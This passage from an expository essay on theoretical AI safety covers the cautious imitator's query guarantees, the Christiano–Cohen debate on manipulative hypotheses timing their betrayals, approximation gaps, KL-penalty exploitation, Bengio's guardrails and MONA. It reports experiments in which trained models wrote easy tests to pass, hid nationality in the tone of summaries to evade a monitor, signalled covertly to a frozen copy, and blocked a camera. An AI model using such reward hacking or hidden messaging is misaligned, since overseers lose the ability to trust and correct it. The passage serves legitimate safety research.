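| Hypothesis 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The imitator replies on its own with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.2. If hypothesis 2 is true, the demonstrator chooses to reply in 70% of queries. The total probability of a reply is then 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, and that of waiting is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16.

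As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times its probability if the demonstrator acted alone, so a manipulative hypothesis can steer the outcome only slightly. If the demonstrator would choose either of two actions with probability 0.5, and a manipulative hypothesis predicts 0.4 and 0.6, the totals become 0.45 and 0.55. If a manipulative hypothesis is certain of an action that the demonstrator would never take, the lowest probability that the top set assigns to each action is 0. The imitator then queries, and the demonstrator's choice eliminates the hypothesis.

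The guarantee depends on the true model being in the top set, which it always is when its posterior weight is at least α. In the earlier example, five manipulative models pushed the true environment, which had a weight of 0.02, out of the pessimistic agent's top set. The imitator's rule with α = 0.01 would have kept it.

A careless choice of α can still fail. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman considered 10 billion equally weighted hypotheses. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 of them, so the true hypothesis is probably not in the set, and those that are can all make treacherous predictions of the demonstrator's actions at the same moment. With α below one in 10 billion, the set includes all 10 billion hypotheses.

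Cohen and colleagues tested the design on an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves for good if the recommendations start to look as though they were chosen to suit the wrong tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request. The imitator queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client ever left.

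### The theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions. The first theorem limits the cubes of the query probabilities, summed over the imitator's infinite lifetime:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The cube comes from how the imitator learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a learner that sees every outcome, the squared disagreement within the top set has a finite sum. The imitator sees the demonstrator's action only when it queries, which happens with probability θ, and this adds another factor of θ to the proof.

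The second theorem is that the truth stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 99% when α = w/100. This theorem and the matching result for the pessimistic agent both follow from Ville's inequality.

The last theorem concerns any event B in the first t steps. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator took every action. With the imitator in charge, the probability that B happens and the truth never leaves the top set is at most

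t²s / ( ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + ⅓(t²s/p)^(1/3)) )³.

This limit goes to zero as p does. Any event that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator therefore stays unlikely under the imitator, however bad it would be.

The proof multiplies the factors 1 + θ from every step. If the query probabilities added up to at most 3 in every history, the product would be at most e³, about 20, and a one-in-a-million event would have at most a one-in-50,000 chance. But B may consist of exactly those histories in which the imitator queries unusually often, so the proof can't use this bound, and the limit falls much more slowly than p does.

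Unlike BoMAI's safety theorem, these results hold at finite times, because the imitator never relies on a single model. When a hypothesis in the imitator's top set makes a false prediction, its disagreement with the truth raises the chance of a query. A manipulative hypothesis therefore has no advantage if it predicts accurately for a million steps before making a false prediction. In the 2021 discussion, Cohen described the queries as becoming infrequent but still "well-timed".

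### What the guarantee assumes

The first assumption is that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the imitator's hypotheses. Cohen argued in his post that this is less demanding than it sounds, because an imitator can be bigger than the person it models and doesn't have to model the whole world. But the paper acknowledges that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly, and the assumption is often unrealistic.

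The last theorem also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator respond differently depending on who chose an action, a condition Cohen and colleagues call fairness. For example, a client violates fairness by treating a message differently after learning that a machine wrote it.

The designers must also set α well below the truth's prior weight w, which they don't know, and the paper has no general advice on how to estimate it. With α = w/100, the sum's limit s is about 24 million · |A| / w⁴, so halving w makes the limit 16 times larger.

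Even in a favourable case, with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, s is 960 million. As with BoMAI's exploration bound, the first theorem therefore gives no information about query rates until the imitator has taken more than 960 million steps, or about 30 years at one per second.

The theorem about unlikely events is weaker still. A short calculation that isn't in the paper, based on the theorem's proof, shows that its bound is below 1 only if p is less than e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). For 1,000 steps in the same favourable case, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰. The factors 1 + θ are never above 2, so their product is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is enough to give a bound below 1 when p is below about 10⁻³⁰¹. The theorem improves on this simpler bound only after about 3s steps, which is nearly three billion here.

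So the guarantee applies at finite times, but for realistic numbers it restricts little except events that the demonstrator would cause with probability exactly zero. The imitator can't cause those events while the truth is in its top set. The travel agent's results suggest that actual behaviour can be far better than the limits: in that test s was about 2 × 10⁵⁰, compared with 487 actual queries. But none of the half-million hypotheses in the test was manipulative.

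### Christiano's hard case

Paul Christiano's first comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* showed that the large limits are partly unavoidable, so loose proofs can't fully explain them.

He imagined N hypotheses about a person who behaves predictably, one of them correct, and a series of N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which can't be identified beforehand, all the incorrect hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, the correct action would be catastrophic according to a single incorrect hypothesis. The imitator can't ignore a single dissenting hypothesis, because on the critical decision the dissenting hypothesis is the correct one. It therefore has to keep asking until that decision arrives, and the number of queries grows in proportion to N, or 1/w.

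Christiano thought that w might be less than 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion, which would make such a bound absurd. Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than 1/w in the worst case, and that his own bound was worse. But he found the worst case "pretty preposterous" as a description of early learning. He argued that most wrong hypotheses predict badly, and guessed that at least half of those that outweigh the true one would fail to predict a given paragraph. As long as this holds, each observation roughly doubles the true hypothesis's weight, and the dependence on 1/w is only logarithmic.

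As they do for the pessimistic agent, Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator take the first actions, so that the theorems can start from a higher w.

Demonstrations can't rule out manipulative hypotheses that predict the demonstrator perfectly until they switch to false predictions. Once only these and the true hypothesis remain, w depends on their relative prior weights. If the manipulative hypotheses together have 2ᵏ times the prior weight of the true one, w is about 2⁻ᵏ, and α has to be smaller than that.

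Christiano replied that in that case Cohen was relying mostly on the early, logarithmic phase, which the theorem doesn't cover, and that somebody should formalize that step. Cohen agreed, but feared the formal version might just be his English argument written in symbols and labelled "Assumption 2".

### The cost for k = 10 and k = 100

Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that does much better than the paper's bound when there are only two actions and every hypothesis is deterministic. The designers must know an upper limit m on the combined prior weight of manipulative hypotheses and a lower limit w on the weight of the true hypothesis. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below w. It then takes an action only if the hypotheses predicting it outweigh those predicting the other action by more than m, or if all the remaining hypotheses predict it. Otherwise it queries.

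The margin m ensures that the manipulative hypotheses can't have decided the outcome. At first, each query eliminates about half of the remaining weight, so roughly log(1/m) queries bring it down to about m. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight at least w, so the second phase can take only about m/w = 2ᵏ queries.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for predictable people. When people behave partly at random, manipulative hypotheses can shift probabilities slightly instead of making false predictions, and he expected the number of queries to be about the square of m/w. Cohen was a little less sure that the argument would carry over, because query probabilities can shrink to zero and still add up to infinity.

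The table compares the three estimates. The first results column gives s for two actions, with w = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ) and α = w/100. The other two columns omit constants and the logarithmic term.

| Manipulative weight relative to the truth | Limit in Cohen and colleagues' theorem | Kosoy's sketch | Christiano's guess for random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (equal) | 9.6 × 10⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| k = 10 (about 1,000 times) | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
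| k = 100 (about 10³⁰ times) | 1.2 × 10¹²⁸ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

For k = 10, a person answering 50 queries a day could finish Kosoy's 1,000 in three weeks. A million queries would take about six years at one a minute for eight hours a day. For k = 100, even the method that needs the fewest queries of the three would take 4 × 10²² years at one query per second.

Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising for the intended model to be 100 bits longer than an effective manipulative one. Cohen's best guess was that the intended model would be shorter, and nobody has resolved the disagreement.

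### Would manipulative hypotheses spread out their betrayals?

Reaching this many queries requires very many hypotheses that betray at different times, not just a high ratio. Cohen pointed out that if a single manipulative hypothesis has a million times the weight of the truth, one query is enough to stop its betrayal.

Christiano replied that if one manipulative hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ manipulative hypotheses no longer than the truth, because the first can be padded with up to 100 extra bits. If the extra bits do nothing, all the copies betray at the same time and a single query eliminates them. But the extra bits could specify when to betray, and 100 bits are enough to encode 2¹⁰⁰ different times.

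Cohen thought the hypotheses would have little reason to spread their betrayals over time. Taking turns would exhaust the demonstrator's patience, but each hypothesis that betrays loses its influence, and only the others benefit. He expected most to prefer the same few moments, when a false prediction would have the greatest effect. Hubinger asked why they wouldn't coordinate, since cooperative hypotheses also exist and would outlast those that betray early. Cohen answered that hypotheses can't observe or influence one another, and that any hypothesis that didn't cooperate would benefit just as much from the others' cooperation.

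Christiano objected that a competent manipulator will avoid a moment that many others would choose, because the imitator is almost certain to query then. It will choose a less important moment when a query is unlikely. Operators who can make a billion queries but face a billion competent manipulators should therefore expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity.

This argument assumes that the operators have a limited number of queries and use them at the moments that look most dangerous. Cohen answered that the hypotheses predict first and their disagreement triggers the query, so the operators don't choose when to query. With a low enough α, this check covers every moment. A manipulative hypothesis could then only shift probabilities slightly, or take effect later if the operators raised α, for instance after a billion queries.

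Cohen is right about the algorithm as he defined it, so the timing of betrayals affects how often it asks for help, but not its safety. But his last possibility is serious, because operators can't tell how many manipulative hypotheses remain, and a system that keeps asking puts them under constant pressure to loosen the threshold that protects them.

### Hubinger's objection and the limits of the result

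Hubinger first objected that the paper had assumed the problem away by treating the imitator as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah answered that Bayesian updating itself selects models and can select one with its own goals. The paper shows how to prevent such a model from taking control. Hubinger withdrew the objection and said he was "a lot more excited" about the work.

His next objection was that the guarantee comes from keeping many hypotheses and acting only when all of them, including the true one, agree. Training a neural network is a local search that stops at one easily found model, and nothing forces it to find the true one as well. In reply to a similar comment, Cohen said he claimed to solve the problem only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

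Kosoy pointed out another gap, which applies even to an ideal reasoner. A hypothesis might attack through the physical side effects of running it, such as the machine's effects on its surroundings. Taking the lowest probability of each action does not address this, and Cohen accepted the point.

Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the imitator's probability of causing a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. He thought the number must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen said his bound on the divergence between imitator and demonstrator doesn't approach zero, however much data the imitator has.

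### Is imitation safe without the queries?

Cohen and Hutter have since defended imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that even an advanced supervised learning algorithm, trained to imitate people, would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever done so, so an algorithm that did would be an extremely poor imitator, and an advanced one should be a good imitator.

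They respond to six arguments against this view. Most involve a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its behaviour. One is Christiano's 2016 argument about the universal prior. Another, by Hubinger and colleagues, concerns a learned model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later.

The problem with the simple argument is that an imitator can be very good on average and still fail on the step that matters. An imitator that departs from human behaviour once in a million actions would pass almost any test of ordinary length. People could easily recognize the failure as inhuman, but only after it happened. The cautious imitator's queries are meant to catch that action, and an ordinary imitator has no equivalent. Ordinary imitation therefore makes disaster less likely only to the extent that hijacking is rare, which opponents of the simple argument dispute.

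Other critics accept that imitation is fairly safe but doubt that it is useful enough. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it imitates. It proposes instead to predict what people would write under unusual conditions, which could yield work that no person seen so far would produce. In their paper on the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter similarly expected an imitator to act mostly as its mentor would, and they considered the pessimistic agent worth having only because it might do much better than some mentors.

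An imitator could still contribute to a more capable system. Cohen and colleagues, for example, propose using one as a reference policy to keep a reward-seeking agent within familiar behaviour. Christiano was interested in a different use, in which many imitated people answer a hard question together by passing parts of it to further imitations of themselves. He thought a faithful simulation of such a group would be valuable, but that the group itself would probably not be aligned with what people want. Cohen expected the error bounds to combine across the imitations, but said they "would definitely grow".

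## Whether the guarantees transfer to systems that can be built

No physical computer can run BoMAI, the pessimistic agent or the cautious imitator in full, so any practical version must be an approximation. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen expected a practical BoMAI to replace exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search, which examines a sample of possible futures, or with something better. He warned that people would have to check whether each approximation breaks benignity, most plausibly by "introducing a new attack surface for optimization daemons". An optimization daemon is a subprogram that arises inside a search or training process and pursues goals of its own. Cohen was content to leave this research for later.

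Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that came long before AlphaZero. AlphaZero doesn't inherit minimax's guarantee of perfect play, but its wins measure its strength. Benignity can't be tested this way, because a tampered-memory model predicts as well as a benign one until an agent acts on it.

The proofs rely on four things that a buildable system lacks: a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, exact posterior weights, exact planning, and a computer that stands outside the world it models.

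### When every hypothesis is wrong

The learning theorems rely on comparing each rival hypothesis with the true environment μ. If μ isn't among the hypotheses, its prior weight w(μ) is 0, and a bound on the total error such as ln(1/w(μ)) becomes infinite.

Part of the theory still holds if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues point out that the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, meaning those with the lowest average log loss. But the hypothesis that best predicts ordinary data may be badly wrong about a rare danger.

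Suppose a sensor reads 1 with probability 0.6, and an untried action would cause harm with probability 0.3. Hypothesis A assigns these events probabilities of 0.55 and 0.01, while hypothesis B assigns 0.8 and 0.3. Both are wrong about the sensor, but only B is right about the harm. If they start with equal weights, A typically has about 20,000 times B's weight after 100 readings. A cautious learner that ignores hypotheses with less than 1% of the weight would typically drop B after about 46 readings. It would then estimate the risk of harm at 1%, however cautiously it combined its remaining hypotheses.

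Ebtekar and Cohen's successor to the pessimistic agent is less exposed to this problem. The versions of its world-models that predict disaster after an unprecedented event keep at least a minimum share of the posterior, whichever models predict best. The safety argument involves no comparison with the true environment μ, so it should hold even if every hypothesis is wrong. But the limit on how long the agent depends on its mentors requires μ to have positive weight.

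### Context trees and neural networks

MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known runnable approximation of AIXI, computes exact posteriors by using a limited class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a tree that uses the last few bits of the history to assign a probability to the next bit. There are 5 possible trees that use at most the last two bits, 677 for four bits and 458,330 for five, and the number continues to grow rapidly. Context-tree weighting computes the exact mixture of all these trees, and its work per bit grows only linearly with the maximum number of past bits they use.

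These trees are too simple to contain simulated agents. A tree with fixed probabilities makes the same prediction after any two histories that end in the same bits, so it can't count a million steps and then switch to false predictions. The same limit also excludes the true environment from the model class. A tree with a depth of 96 bits uses only the last 12 characters of text, which isn't enough to tell which question an operator is answering.

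BoMAI's safety theorem gives no useful guarantee for a model class made up of short context trees, such as the one MC-AIXI-CTW uses. A benign model must match a real-world feature exactly under every sequence of actions, and no short tree can do that for rewards given by a human. MC-AIXI-CTW is safe from simulated inhabitants because its hypotheses are too weak to simulate them, and this protection disappears as designers add hypotheses capable of memory and planning.

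A large neural network can represent much more, possibly including a planner, but nobody can write down the prior that its training implicitly uses. Cohen and colleagues cite, but don't take for granted, an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If he is right, trained networks may inherit the universal prior's problem with manipulative models along with its strengths. If he is wrong, theorems about the universal prior have little bearing on neural networks. BoMAI's penalty on memory would be missing in either case.

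The training process might also create an optimizer directly, and neither Christiano nor Cohen treated a learned world-model as a reliable way to avoid this. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano asked whether, if goal-directed subprograms prove hard to avoid in systems trained to act, they would be much easier to avoid in systems trained only to predict. He would have bet against their being much easier to avoid at even odds, but not at two to one, which suggests that he gave it a probability between a third and a half. Cohen guessed that such subprograms were about equally likely to appear in predictive models and in imitators, though he wasn't sure he had understood the question.

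### When the posterior is approximate

BoMAI has to find the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. A practical search stops at a good hypothesis and may never examine a benign one with higher weight. The memory penalty lowers the rank of large models, but this can't help if the search has missed the smaller ones.

Cautious agents have a harder problem because they depend on hypotheses with tiny weights. In an earlier example, the punishing model that stops the pessimistic agent from causing an unprecedented event had a posterior weight of about 10⁻¹⁷. If a designer approximated the posterior by drawing a million hypotheses at random, according to their weights, the chance of drawing that model even once would be about one in 100 billion. A 95% chance would require about 3 × 10¹⁷ draws. An adversarial search for pessimistic hypotheses might find it much sooner, but a search that usually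 succeeds doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding a top set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the necessary probabilities, and ask how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes. An estimator that is accurate on average can still be exploited. If it wrongly passes one in a million dangerous actions, an agent that searches ten million dangerous but highly rewarded actions can expect to find about ten that pass.

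### When planning is approximate

Exact planning is infeasible even for a short conversation. If BoMAI writes ten messages of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible sequences. Christiano objected in the same discussion that this search is also wasteful. A group with one person for each plan could check them all, but they would probably find a cleverer method.

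Imperfect planning has a limited effect on BoMAI's performance theorem. If the planner always finds a policy whose predicted reward is at most 0.2 below the mentor's, BoMAI's long-run shortfall should also be at most 0.2 per episode. The safety argument is more fragile, because it shows that the world-model is benign but assumes that the planner does nothing except maximize predicted reward. A learned planner might contain a subprogram that chooses among high-scoring messages according to its own goals, in which case BoMAI's message could be dangerous even with a benign world-model.

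The pessimistic agent depends on exact planning in another way, because it is certain to defer only if its best worst-case value is exactly 0. A planner with an error of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish 0 from 0.01, so the agent may act when the theorem requires the mentor to take over. The designers could treat every value up to 0.01 as 0, but they would need a proven limit on the planner's error.

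Christiano recommended stating an assumption about what the planner can do, then showing how to use any planner that satisfies it. This would make the gap explicit, but someone would still have to show that a trained planner satisfies the assumption.

### When the computer is part of the world

In the proofs, an agent is a program that sends actions into a world and receives observations back. BoMAI's safety theorem also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer. But a real computer is a physical object that uses electricity, gives off heat and can break.

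Suppose the operator can hear BoMAI's cooling fan, which speeds up during difficult calculations, and types a comment about the noise. The comment depends on how BoMAI chose its message as well as on the message itself. A world-model that receives only the message can't predict the comment exactly unless it simulates BoMAI's calculation. That calculation involves running the world-models, including this one, so the world-model would have to simulate itself.

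An ideal universal-prior agent is uncomputable, so a world containing one may be uncomputable too. The agent considers only computable worlds, so the true world may not be among them. A physical computer avoids this problem, but it can't run a complete simulation of a world that includes itself. Cole Wyeth attributes manipulative models to the same omission, which is that the universal prior doesn't represent the predictor as a machine inside the world.

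One possible remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as part of the same sequence as its observations. But then an unusual action becomes evidence about the agent. Suppose the agent is 99.9% confident that it works normally. It presses a button with probability one in a million if it works normally, and half the time if it is malfunctioning. Given that it presses the button, the probability of a malfunction is 99.8%. The agent would therefore predict the button's effects almost entirely from the malfunction hypothesis, even if pressing it would be harmless and useful.

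A computer inside the world can also corrupt its own evidence. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts harm with one that predicts only whether a recording system reports harm. The ratio of the theories' weights stays constant while the recorder works, but data from a faulty recorder favor the second theory. A large enough top set probably contains both theories until the first failure. If tampering with the recorder is harm under the first theory, a cautious system could try to avoid that failure. It has to succeed the first time, because a recorder failure produces evidence for the wrong theory.

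### Why staying close to a Bayesian imitator is not enough

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model with rewards and penalize it for departing from a base model that predicts text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examine whether this penalty restrains a capable agent when the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

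KL(π ‖ ξ) = E[ log( π(a) / ξ(a) ) ],

where a is a whole sequence of actions chosen by the agent's policy π, and ξ(a) is the probability that the imitator gives to the sequence. It measures how much evidence an observer would expect to get that the actions came from π and not from the imitator. The paper uses the highest value over all possible observations.

A small divergence from an imitator doesn't imply a small divergence from the person it imitates. Suppose the person never presses a red button, while the imitator and the agent each press it with probability 0.005. The agent's divergence from the imitator is 0, but its divergence from the person is infinite. The imitator has too little data to rule out that the person would press the button, and the agent can exploit that uncertainty.

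The paper's main theorem shows how serious this can become with a universal prior. Take an event E that has just happened for the first time, and any target value v below the highest value that a policy could achieve. Some policy π achieves more than v with a divergence of at most

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d bits.

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes the reward objective, and K(E) is the length of the shortest one that recognizes the event. The third term is the length of the shortest program that computes the product of v and the imitator's probability for the history h. The constant d covers the code for a planning search. The third term can be small because v can be chosen to make the product a simple number, though this may reduce the reward.

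For every hypothesis about the person, the proof constructs a copy that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that the person will follow the reward-seeking policy π. Evidence from before E can't distinguish a hypothesis from its copy. If the extra code in each copy takes 100 bits, the copies together keep at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the posterior, so after E the imitator assigns any sequence of actions at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that π assigns it.

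The pessimistic agent's punishing models are copies of the same kind. That agent treats a low-weight copy as a reason to avoid an action, whereas an agent that only stays close to the Bayesian imitator can treat such a copy as a reason to allow one.

The required divergence doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life. In this example, π can depart from everything the person would do for 10,000 actions with an average divergence of 0.01 bits per action. A patient agent could imitate the person until a suitable event occurs, using almost none of its allowed divergence before then. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, the unit of text a language model produces.

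More data from trusted people helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time. The complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a simply described step number is one such event. These events made the pessimistic agent defer too often, and here they give a reward-seeking agent repeated opportunities.

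### A teacher that says nothing

To see whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a language model to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and served as the teacher's base policy. The teacher's reward was the sentiment of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by another program. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

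The teacher had a total divergence limit of either 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The researchers built this limit into the policy because a constant penalty per token was difficult to tune. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat teachers learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, and the scoring program gave these a neutral reward of 0.5. The teachers used much of their budget to establish this pattern, but continuing it used little more. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into each conversation. The 10-nat teachers tried the same strategy with less success.

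GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first, with margins of error of at most about five percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" teacher | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A budget of 10 nats roughly allows an agent to adopt a behaviour that the base model gives a probability of one in 22,000. The researchers find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers' conversations would consist of repeated silence in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the trained teacher is probably further from real teachers than from the base model. This is a guess, because they didn't measure how common such conversations are in the training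 data.

Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total budget left empty messages about equally common for the 10-nat teachers and made them more common for the 20-nat teachers. This supports the theorem's description of an agent that uses its budget mainly at the start.

The experiment is based on the theorem's idea, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian imitator, and the policy in the proof is simple because it maximizes reward, which isn't why silence is simple. A base model could also give too much probability to blank text because of an ordinary training error. Cohen and colleagues say that both the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly. But their results show that reward training can amplify a simple behaviour that the base model rarely produces.

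### A penalty based on the cautious imitator

The paper proposes measuring divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as that imitator's top set contains the true hypothesis, the probability it assigns to an action can't exceed the person's own, so the penalty for the action is at least as large as it would be if the designers could measure divergence from the person directly.

Suppose the person would never take some action, but the Bayesian imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that takes the action with certainty has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from this imitator, which is within a limit of 10 nats. The cautious imitator gives the action a probability of 0, so no finite limit allows it.

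This proposal inherits a theorem from Cohen and colleagues, who had already proved that the truth will probably stay in the top set forever if α is small enough. But the cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1, leaving no policy within the budget, so the agent must be able to stop and ask for help when that happens. Its designers could give interrupted plans a value of 0, so that it acts whenever the budget allows.

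Nobody can yet test the full proposal on a language model because efficiently approximating the cautious imitator is an open problem. An ensemble of separately trained models is an obvious candidate, but models that agree may all have missed the same danger. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

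### A guardrail that satisfies its theorem

The exploding-bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues comes much closer to meeting the assumptions of a proof. Ten hidden binary values determine each action's average reward, so there are only 1,024 theories. One of them is true, and an ordinary computer can update their weights exactly. The computer is also outside the simulated world.

The theorem uses the same kind of top set as the cautious imitator. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set is at least the true risk. In this experiment, the true theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005.

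A weaker bound does not use the top set. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its estimate of harm, takes the largest product, and divides that by the true theory's prior weight times the accepted probability of failure. For a 95% guarantee in the bandit, this means multiplying the largest product by 20,480. The result is below 1 only if that product is below about 0.00005, so the bound will often be uninformative.

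In simulation, guardrails with a large α overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, they usually underestimated it. A developer who checked only the overall rate of overestimates could therefore miss the most serious errors.

Even perfect risk estimates don't guarantee that an agent will be safe over its lifetime. The researchers included a guardrail that knew each action's true risk and blocked any action above a chosen threshold. With a 10% threshold, an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. The theorem bounds the estimate for each action, so the designers still have to decide how much total risk to accept.

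The theorem applies in this experiment because the world is tiny and no hypothesis contains a reasoner. The experiment therefore tests how useful a cautious guardrail can be when its assumptions hold, but not whether the guardrail can handle manipulative models or a set of hypotheses that leaves out the true one.

### Myopia in trained agents

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a form of myopic training that can be applied to current language models. The method trains the agent to choose each action to maximize the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn a long plan if the overseer approves of each step, but training never reinforces a step because of the later rewards it actually leads to.

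This boundary is stricter than BoMAI's because BoMAI maximizes the total reward over a whole episode. If BoMAI wrote tests for a program and then earned reward for passing them in the same episode, it would have an incentive to write easy tests. MONA is meant to remove that incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with a Gemini 1.5 Flash model. The model first wrote tests and was rewarded for their validity and correctness, but not their thoroughness. It then wrote code and was rewarded for passing those tests. Ordinary training produced easy tests and poor code. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. They ran each method with ten random seeds. They had prompted the model to begin as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, so its starting behaviour was somewhat artificial.

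In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality matched the correct decision every time and the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide information about nationality in the tone of its summary, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's score was about the best possible without using nationality. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's score but didn't affect MONA's. The experiment used five seeds for each method.

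In the third task, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so blocking the camera to score with a second box is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but MONA agents did not. Random errors in the overseer's judgement made MONA agents complete the task less reliably, although a moderately longer planning horizon could often restore good performance without leading them to block the camera.

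Approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, because basing it on the actual outcome restores the incentive to manipulate that outcome. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the later decision, and the result of that decision determined the approval for the summary. The agent learned to send hidden information to the frozen copy, even though it was no longer cooperating with its own future self.

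MONA's theorem uses the same kind of causal diagram as BoMAI's informal safety argument. It shows that at each step the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but no incentive to control later states or rewards. It doesn't show that a trained network will follow these incentives. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model could acquire a "character" that pursues a multi-step plan even though this training doesn't encourage it. MONA also doesn't prevent the agent from deceiving the overseer in a single step.

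MONA is myopic like BoMAI, but BoMAI's safety theorem doesn't apply to it because MONA has no sealed room and no prior that penalizes models of the outside world. The experiments show that shortening the objective can remove some learned forms of cheating, but none tests whether simulated inhabitants could use a myopic agent for their own plans.

Another drawback of the method is that an overseer may reject a good plan because people don't understand it. Expert players, for example, at first mistook one of AlphaGo's best moves against Lee Sedol for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate reliably. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient.

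### From a cautious oracle to Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme aims to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals, and that could act as a guardrail for other systems. The harm bounds are part of its mathematical motivation, but the open problems Bengio and colleagues list closely match the assumptions that fail in practice.

A complete theory of the world is too large to calculate with. One proposal is to use partial explanations instead, much as a person imagines a few ways a plan could go wrong. This might remove the need for a single hypothesis that describes everything correctly, but it would require proving a new bound for partial theories. A set of partial explanations could also omit the one that predicts harm, just as a small set of the most probable hypotheses can omit the true one.

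Specifying harm is another problem. Bengio has proposed teaching a system to turn ordinary statements into variables with probabilities, while keeping several possible interpretations of an ambiguous statement. A guardrail could then evaluate an action under the interpretation that makes it look most dangerous. This applies caution to uncertainty about what people mean as well as uncertainty about the world, but the intended meaning still has to be among the system's interpretations.

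The programme also needs a way to correct for errors in the neural networks that estimate these probabilities. Scientist AI uses the idea of a cautious Bayesian guardrail, but the guardrail's theorem doesn't apply to it until there is a proven limit on those errors for the actions that an agent actually proposes. Even a passive predictor with no goals can approve a catastrophic action if its estimate is wrong, and an agent that learns from its approvals may find the actions that it wrongly approves.
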